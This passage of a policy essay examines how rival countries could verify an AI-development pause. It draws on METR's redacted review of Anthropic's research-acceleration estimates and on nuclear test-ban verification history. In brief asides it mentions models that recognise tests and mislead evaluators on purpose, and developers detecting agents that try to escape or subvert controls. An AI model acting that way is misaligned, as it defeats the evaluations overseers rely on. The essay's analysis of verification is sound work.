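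Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that its full evidence made a stronger case than the public version. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

### The review of Anthropic's August risk report

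On the same day, METR published a shorter document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had published the risk report on 14 August, which covered the period up to 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on that date were low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

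The disagreement was about how close Anthropic had come to that threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

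Both versions could be honest, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who read only the public version would not have known how narrow the margin was or how unsure Anthropic was about it. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An agreement could let Arden remove confidential evidence from a report but forbid it from removing or shortening the statement of uncertainty.

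Suppose Arden had promised to keep its research below twice its earlier pace. Arden could announce that it had complied, while an evaluator using the same data reported that it might not have. Officials in Country B would need the estimate and its interval to see that the two statements were compatible.

METR's review also shows why a report needs an expiry date. It came out 16 weeks after the period it covered. The Indian Express reported that by then Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, one in August or September and one in September or October. METR's agreement that the July models posed little risk did not cover the newer ones.

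### Why neither report verified a pause

For its November findings, METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving, not whether the company had kept a promise. Anthropic had not promised to stop training during the assessment. Infobae announced the findings with the headline that Anthropic had not put the brakes on AI, which readers could easily contrast with the chief executive's call in September for a slower pace. In its other report, METR examined Anthropic's argument about risk.

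METR's main method would also be a poor way to check a pause. If Arden stopped all progress for six weeks in a year, its progress for that year would fall by about 12%. An estimate of 1.9 would become about 1.7, well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An evaluator looking at test scores might not be able to tell whether a promised pause had happened.

The gaps in METR's access would also matter more if the goal were to verify a pause. An evaluator can estimate a rate of progress without a few sensitive figures, but records missing from one cluster could hide a forbidden training run. METR's access to data on training computation was a useful start, but it would also have needed complete job lists, evidence about undeclared chips, and a claim that specified dates.

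Anthropic did not present the assessment as a check on restraint either. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and had begun well before it.

### Who decides what to publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both of METR's November reports. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the reports' findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic could therefore remove important evidence, but it could not stop METR from saying that the evidence was missing. Some of Anthropic's other evaluators need its approval to publish at all.

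Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. In the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo said each report would give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

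The rule on unfavourable findings is a useful protection, and METR mentions no similar rule in describing its terms with Anthropic. But it could be hard to enforce. If a training log shows that OpenAI ignored a warning, the log is both unfavourable and confidential, and OpenAI can honestly cite confidentiality as its reason for redacting it. In an arrangement between rivals, a referee accepted by both sides could read the redacted passage and decide whether protecting the secret required removing all of it.

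Apollo still needs OpenAI's attestation for anything it learns only from an employee. For example, an engineer might mention that a paused run had restarted. If OpenAI attests to this, readers get a statement that the company has to stand behind. If OpenAI declines, readers may hear of the refusal but not of what the engineer said.

How much Country B can learn from a refusal depends on how often Arden would refuse even if it had kept its promise. Suppose Arden would refuse to attest in 10% of cases if it had kept its promise and 60% if it had broken it. A refusal would then raise Country B's estimate of a breach from 20% to 60%. If Arden's policy were to refuse every request, Country B would learn nothing from a refusal. The parties could prevent this by agreeing beforehand on a list of facts to which Arden must attest, such as the date of its last checkpoint, and treating any refusal on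 the list as a failed check.

In 2025 OpenAI answered set questions like these when it completed an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR said the answers increased its confidence that its test results were not misleading. An attestation would be more useful to a rival government if the evaluator could later check it against the logs and if there were a penalty for a false one.

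### The argument over publishing evidence

In September, before Anthropic redacted her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers could reach their own conclusions. She thought outside scientists may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

She expected three benefits. Developers could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which legal and social obstacles rarely let them do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than employees from going faster, could help set safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a developer to hire a lenient one. She accepted that perfect openness was impossible. For instance, METR did not publish its prompts or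 code from the Hugging Face investigation.

McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the costs and benefits. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

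Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in keeping these secrets, especially as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But McCandlish's argument about safety could still be correct, because if METR had published a method that doubled the speed of research, a competitor could have adopted it within weeks. Cotra's first benefit depends on developers copying what they read, which is also what McCandlish fears.

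They mostly concern different information, though. Describing how Arden detects agents that try to escape would help Boreal make its own models safer, while describing how Arden's agents design experiments might help Boreal build stronger ones. The second kind was central to METR's assessment, so Anthropic had a reasonable case for redacting some of it. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic needed to redact so much.

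The case for redaction is weaker when an evaluator is checking a pause. Boreal could not build a better model from a list of dates, chip-hours and checkpoint hashes. Arden may have good reason to hide the names of its experiments, but the evaluator can replace those with numbers. If Arden says it must remove most of the evidence for a pause, officials in Country B should be much more suspicious than they would be of a redacted study of research methods.

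### Public, government-only and sealed versions

Evaluator A could write several versions of its report on Arden. A public version would let independent scientists check the calculations and make it harder for either government to misrepresent the result. It would also be the most heavily redacted, because Boreal could read it. Its main value to officials in Country B would be that it publicly commits Evaluator A to conclusions that others may later prove wrong.

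A government-only version could contain more, but its usefulness depends heavily on which government receives it. After the November assessment, Mowshowitz supported journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That would help American lawmakers, but a Chinese official would gain almost nothing from it, since the lawmakers might keep quiet about anything that embarrassed the United States.

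If Country B's government also receives the fuller version, its own experts can check the evidence. But those experts may pass Arden's secrets to Boreal, and Country A would have to assume that they will. The version for both governments should therefore contain all the evidence about compliance, such as job dates, chip-hours and refused requests, but leave out training methods. In a paired arrangement, Evaluator B could compare that version with the original records and confirm that nothing relevant to the promise was missing.

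The evaluator could also seal the full report. It would publish a hash of the report on the day it finished, so that any later change could be detected, and then encrypt the report. The parties could split the key among Country A, Country B and a neutral country so that any two of them together could open it. They would agree in advance on when to open it, for example if the evaluators' reports conflicted.

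A sealed report gives officials in Country B no new evidence when they must decide whether Boreal should continue its pause. It does give Evaluator A a reason to be careful, because others may later compare its public conclusions with what it knew. Country A would have to accept that Country B and the neutral country could open the report without its consent. If Country A insisted on a veto, Country B could not count on ever seeing evidence of a breach.

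## Moving from parallel evaluation to common inspectors

If Country A can veto the release of a report on Arden, officials in Country B may want a single inspection body that can enter data centres in both countries. One argument for still starting with separate evaluators is that common inspectors need an agreed standard, or they will argue at every site about what counts as a breach. Negotiators need comparable evidence from both countries to write that standard. Separate evaluators can gather it while each country admits few foreigners or none. When the evaluators report what they couldn't check, the governments also learn which powers the common inspectors will need.

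Each step of this argument is open to doubt. Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons, and three of those cases show where the argument holds.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused, and one reason it gave was that it could not verify Soviet compliance. Like Arden, the Soviet Union was claiming restraint to a rival that had little reason to trust it.

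Without waiting for its government, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. It said the permanent instruments, in deep boreholes, would detect explosions as small as a few tons at the Soviet site.

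American seismologists set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The Soviet leadership formally backed the project the same day in the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), which also instructed the party's propaganda department to publicise the work. The Soviet government clearly wanted good publicity, but the Americans had brought their own instruments and could judge the recordings for themselves.

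*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that the stations measured the background noise of the ground and how strongly seismic waves travelled through the local rock. On 21 July, for example, one station clearly recorded a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away. In September 1987 fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions to show how sensitive the stations were, according to *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1989). These explosions were much like the drills in which evaluators look for mock training runs.

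The United States was less welcoming. The NRDC reported that the administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed American station sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of an American measuring device. The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave another explanation, that American officials objected because the scientists did not represent the Soviet government. The NRDC chose the sites without the Soviet seismologists.

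The Soviet side also kept control of the equipment on its territory. In February 1987, shortly before it resumed testing, it ordered the Americans in Kazakhstan to switch off their instruments for at least three days (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*). A member of the team said they had known this would happen. This deceived nobody, because Moscow had already said it no longer felt bound by the moratorium. But the Americans lost the chance to record a nuclear test from nearby, which would have been very useful for estimating the size of later ones.

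The moratorium lasted about 19 months but had little effect on the longer-term number of tests. From 1984 to 1987 the Soviet Union carried out 61 underground nuclear explosions and the United States 62 (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*). Arden could similarly keep a six-month pause perfectly and then train twice as much.

Historians disagree about how much the project achieved. Amramina and Pilipenko argue in a Russian history of the project that it restarted stalled negotiations. In April 1988 it led to a larger programme, run by American universities, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy, which planned about 20 stations. But the year before, the White House had rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government-run stations, while complaining that seismologists had no data from inside the Soviet Union.

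### Two measurements of one explosion

The American and Soviet governments had been arguing about measurements since the 1970s. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Any seismic station could detect an explosion that big, but it was hard to tell 150 kilotons from 200.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula based on tests of known size. The American formula came mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them much better, so the same explosion looks bigger. In 1965, the United States had seen how large this error could be when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska.

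American analysts knew they had to correct for the rock, but in 1977 a scientific panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the US government's repeated accusations in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. British seismologists made a better correction and got lower yields. Edward Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, called the dispute between the allies the "yield wars" (Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*). The Americans took years to accept that the British figures were more accurate.

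In the treaty, the two countries agreed to exchange the yields and geology of past tests, but only after ratification. The exchange would have improved the measurements of test yields, but the US Senate held back from ratifying partly because some senators doubted those measurements. The exchange did not happen until June 1988.

In December 1987 the governments agreed to measure explosions at each other's test sites. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, the device it had tried to show the seismologists, and the Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements. The agreement allowed both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. President Reagan said in a statement on the day of the first explosion (Reagan Library, 1988) that the United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX.

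CORRTEX uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens. Scientists can estimate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. The method needs the host's cooperation before every test, so it cannot detect secret tests.

This Joint Verification Experiment began in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and continued in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140 kilotons, which was within the limit.

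The results did not really conflict. CORRTEX had a claimed uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 155 kilotons could come from an explosion as small as about 119 kilotons (155/1.3). If the two countries had treated every reading above 150 kilotons as a breach, the United States' own demonstration would have counted as one.

New verification rules followed, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. Each country could measure the yield of the other's tests above 50 kilotons, inspect the site of tests above 35 kilotons and use three seismic stations on the other's territory. According to Ifft, Soviet teams monitored two American tests before testing stopped in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet test under these rules, because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing.

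### The Argentine–Brazilian agency

Argentina and Brazil moved to common inspectors much faster. Both had developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each had reason to worry about the other's intentions. After civilian governments replaced military rule in the 1980s, their presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites. In November 1990 the two countries approved a common system to account for nuclear material. Eight months later, in the Guadalajara agreement, they created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it.

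The agency sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. They compare a plant's records with the material on site, weigh and sample it, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The two countries and the agency also signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1991. After it took effect in 1994, it brought in a second set of inspectors.

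ABACC combines common rules with inspectors who have little reason to protect the plants they visit. An AI agency could copy this by sending Country B's specialists to Arden and Country A's to Boreal, with both groups under the same management. But Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear arsenals to protect, and their relations were already improving when they founded ABACC.

### How well the argument holds up

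The Argentine–Brazilian case supports the claim that inspectors need a standard, since the common accounting system came before the agency. But a standard is not enough. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but had no right to measure each other's tests on site for another 16 years.

It is less clear that negotiators need comparable evidence before setting a standard. The American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Better measurements would not have changed that decision, but they could have prevented many of the later accusations, which were about how to apply the limit rather than what it should be. A restraint agreement could likewise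 start with a simple cap on computation while evaluators work out how to count reinforcement learning.

Separate evaluation is usually less intrusive, especially in a mirrored arrangement. But governments may object even to harmless contact, as the United States did when it kept Soviet seismologists away from sites where all they could have seen was a hole in the ground.

The argument's most useful claim is that gaps in the evidence show which powers inspectors need. In September 1990 the US Senate's intelligence committee, chaired by David Boren, concluded that the government's inability to tell whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit was reason enough to negotiate stronger verification (Boren 1990, *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance*).

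Governments choose which gaps to discuss, and they may not choose the most important ones. CORRTEX helped measure the exact size of announced tests, the gap that the Reagan administration emphasised, but it could not detect secret tests, which would have mattered more for a complete ban. Similarly, Arden and Boreal could spend two years improving their job logs and still have no way to find an undeclared data centre. Evaluators should therefore rank the gaps by how large a breach each could hide.

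### Why AI development is harder to measure

A training run sends out no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, which the host cannot stop from reaching other countries. Physicists on both sides also measure the explosion's energy in the same units.

Nuclear material is easier to account for than model weights because nobody can copy it. If a plant received 100 kilograms of enriched uranium and has 95, inspectors know that 5 kilograms are missing or that somebody made a mistake. If Arden copies a model's weights to another building, the originals are still there, so counting them does not reveal the copy. Someone can also improve the model after the inspectors leave, whereas uranium in a sealed container does not become more enriched.

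The meaning of an AI measurement also changes over time. A kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1974 and 1990, but a fixed cap on computation allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Rock can distort seismic measurements, but a model that recognises a test can mislead evaluators on purpose.

Common inspectors could begin by counting chips and checking seals, while separate evaluators continue to test models. Chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material, because they are physical objects with serial numbers and each can be in only one data centre at a time. A joint body that judged capabilities from the start would inherit the evaluators' disagreements about tools, scoring and language.

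### Stages and entry conditions

The stages below would lead from separate reports to common inspectors. The numbers are only suggestions.

| Stage | What the evaluators do | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Both test the same open-weight model and count the chips in a small research cluster in each country | The sides agree on one restraint claim and a shared protocol |
| Separate reports | Evaluator A examines Arden, Evaluator B examines Boreal, and they exchange reports | Their rehearsal results agree within the stated errors |
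| Joint visits | Each evaluator joins the other at a few sites chosen at short notice | Each has found at least 18 of 20 mock forbidden jobs, and both governments have arranged visas, legal protection and security |
| Common chip inspectors | A joint body counts chips, reads power meters and checks seals at declared data centres | Two reporting periods have ended without a serious dispute, or a dispute has arisen that joint visits could not settle |
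| Wider powers | The joint body investigates suspected undeclared sites and takes part in model tests | The governments agree on what evidence justifies a visit and who may refuse one |

An evaluator that finds 18 of 20 mock jobs has an estimated detection probability of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. That is good enough to justify visits but leaves considerable doubt.

Either clean reports or disputes can lead to common chip inspectors. Arden could avoid this stronger inspection indefinitely by causing small disputes if clean reports were the only route to it. Two honest developers would never move to common inspectors if that required a dispute.

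The rehearsal should test the legal text as well as the technology. In October 1998, American and Russian specialists met in Snezhinsk, Russia, to act out an on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. One purpose was to find provisions that needed clarification (*Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*). In an AI exercise, the players could argue about whether an inspector may open a locked rack or photograph a cable. It would be better to have that argument then than during a real inspection, when a forbidden run may be in progress.

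Security measures also take time to prepare. The 1990 nuclear rules let the United States escort Soviet inspectors, control their travel, search their bags and examine their equipment. They also required devices to stop the measuring equipment from collecting other secrets. But three months before the treaty took effect, Boren's committee found that the government had not completed a full assessment of the risks or settled the funding. A host that postponed this work could later use the delay as an excuse to keep inspectors out.

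The governments can exchange calibration data (test settings, reference-model scores and chip specifications) during the rehearsal, before either has promised anything about inspectors. They should not repeat the mistake of delaying this exchange until ratification.

### When the two reports conflict

Suppose both evaluators examine Arden's promise not to use its 100,000 chips for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP over 180 days. Evaluator A cannot account for 5% of the chip-hours, which is too little for such a run even at the chips' theoretical maximum speed, so its report supports Arden's claim. Evaluator B cannot account for 13%, which is enough at 60% of that speed, so its report does not rule out a breach.

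The evaluators should first compare what they counted. They might find that Arden listed some chips as broken, accounting for 6% of the chip-hours, and that only Evaluator A believed this. That would leave a difference of only two percentage points, which could easily come from random sampling. Comparing the margins of error at this stage would have ended the 1988 conflict in Nevada.

If clarification fails, both evaluators repeat the test on fresh samples using the same rules. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for how much independent measurements help. If each may be wrong by a factor of *K*, then *Z* of them together may be wrong by a factor of

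*F* = e^(ln *K* / √*Z*).

Combining three measurements that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5, but only if the errors are random. A thousand more readings with the Nevada formula would still have overestimated the Alaskan explosion by a factor of almost four. Similarly, the evaluators could keep sampling Arden's repair log and still disagree about whether to believe it.

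A third evaluator can help with that kind of dispute. It should receive the records without knowing which side reached which result, so that it has less opportunity to favor an ally. Its job is to find the cause of the difference, because a two-to-one majority would be weak evidence if the third evaluator had made the same assumption as Evaluator A.

In this example, it might recommend a targeted visit to the racks of chips that Arden says are broken. Inspectors could see within hours whether the chips are there and whether they work, but they would need power records to learn how long the chips had been idle. Arden would have to reveal much less than in a general inspection, because the visit would cover only named racks. If Arden refused the visit, its claim would count as unchecked.

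The process has to be quick because Arden's whole fleet could finish the forbidden run in about 29 days. The steps add up to 22 days: three for clarification, seven for a repeated test, ten for the third evaluator and two for the visit. With a million chips, the run would take less than three days, too fast for any committee to respond.

Arden should therefore preserve all its records and switch off the disputed chips on the day the conflict appears. If the chips really are broken, Arden loses nothing by doing this. Boreal would continue its own pause until the 22 days were over.

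The parties also need a rule for honest mistakes. According to Ifft, the 1974 negotiators accepted that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would lead to consultations but would not count as violations. Arden could have a similar allowance for small covered jobs that an engineer starts by accident and the company reports promptly. The allowance should have a limit in FLOP so that Arden can't evade the restriction by repeatedly claiming accidents.

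### Proposals that need less verification

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that the United States and China can currently make binding agreements with real force. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) instead proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share some methods of testing for dangerous abilities. This differs from parallel evaluation because neither country would have to prove that it had stopped anything.

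Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He also thinks officials can learn a lot by talking. If Chinese officials claim to test for a particular risk, American officials should not take their word for it, but a detailed conversation will often reveal whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about the problem. He warned against loosening chip export controls in exchange for safety work, because he thinks work done as a reluctant concession would be poor.

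Sheehan's plan is easier to start than any of the stages above, and worth following even if those stages never happen. It works for precautions that a country would take anyway, but Arden may lose its lead by pausing, so self-interest alone may not be enough to sustain a pause. Conversations are also poor evidence of a pause, because Boreal's engineers could give an excellent account of their safety tests while training a larger model in another building. Sheehan accepts that his approach may become insufficient as the technology develops.

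IFP wants the United States to prepare for verification before deciding whether it needs a slowdown. It recommends using the government's dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. At home, a consortium co-led by CAISI would build test sites for AI hardware and a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants national AI institutes in other countries to work together to develop the technical capacity for verification.

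Joint preparation could replace much of the rehearsal stage, and it commits neither country to a pause. But if an American consortium designs the data centre alone, Chinese engineers will probably suspect a backdoor. They would need to either help design it, or build a matching one and invite Americans to attack it. IFP also recommends stricter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. It thinks the extra time would help manage risks, but Chinese officials may be less willing to prepare for inspections with a country that is trying to hold them back.

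An article in ChinaTalk argues that the United States may not need China's agreement. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, and the author would add two more because American companies hold back their best models for longer. The gap is this small partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. The author estimates that without that help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

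If this is right, Arden has less to fear from pausing alone. In the earlier example with invented numbers, pausing alone was worth 0 to Arden, and pausing made sense only if Arden was at least two-thirds sure that Boreal would too. If pausing alone is worth *x*, the required probability is (2 − *x*)/(3 − *x*). It falls to one half when *x* is 1, to one third when *x* is 1.5, and to zero when *x* is 2, at which point Arden could pause without knowing anything about Boreal.

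The estimate depends heavily on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones, which is hard to measure. American companies are also trying to stop them from copying model outputs. If they succeed, delayed releases will hurt China less. According to the article, limits on computing power or automated research, by contrast, would likely lose the United States a good part of its lead, though probably not all of it. Even a safe American slowdown would not stop Boreal from building a dangerous model a year later. A unilateral pause might be a good way to begin, and Arden could invite a foreign evaluator to confirm it. The Soviet Union did this in 1986 during its moratorium on nuclear tests, but the United States kept testing throughout.

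### Favouritism, false assurance and delay

A fair criticism of separate reports is that each evaluator will favour its home developer. In the 1988 experiment, CORRTEX measured an American test above the limit, but the chief American negotiator said that the yield was "clearly below" it. When uncertain seismic readings put a few Soviet tests above the same limit, his government called them likely violations. Van der Vink and Paine argue that all those Soviet readings were within the expected scatter for explosions of 150 kilotons or less. Two rival evaluators could reduce this bias by agreeing on the decision rule before they see any results, and by each judging some anonymous records from both developers.

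Parallel reports may also reassure people too much. In 1990, Boren's committee accepted that the Soviet Union could slightly exceed the limit without the United States being certain of it, because slight breaches had little clear military value. A large breach would have mattered more, but to hide a 300-kiloton test the Soviet Union would have had to spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars digging an enormous cavity. AI evaluators cannot assume that the breaches they miss are small, because in a very large fleet a small accounting error could hide a whole forbidden run.

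The most serious objection is that a government could use parallel evaluation to delay real inspection. Van der Vink and Paine think this happened with nuclear testing. They quote a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw long discussions of CORRTEX as a way to "stave off demands for the more constraining comprehensive test ban". Paine worked for the NRDC, which wanted such a ban, but Gaffney opposed the ban and had no reason to invent this motive.

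A deadline would make the tactic harder. If joint visits had not begun within a year of the first exchange of reports, the arrangement would lapse, and neither government could keep presenting it as proof of cooperation. But both sides would also lose the reports. Officials who found them useful would be tempted to grant an extension, and a government that wanted to keep inspectors out would count on that extension.
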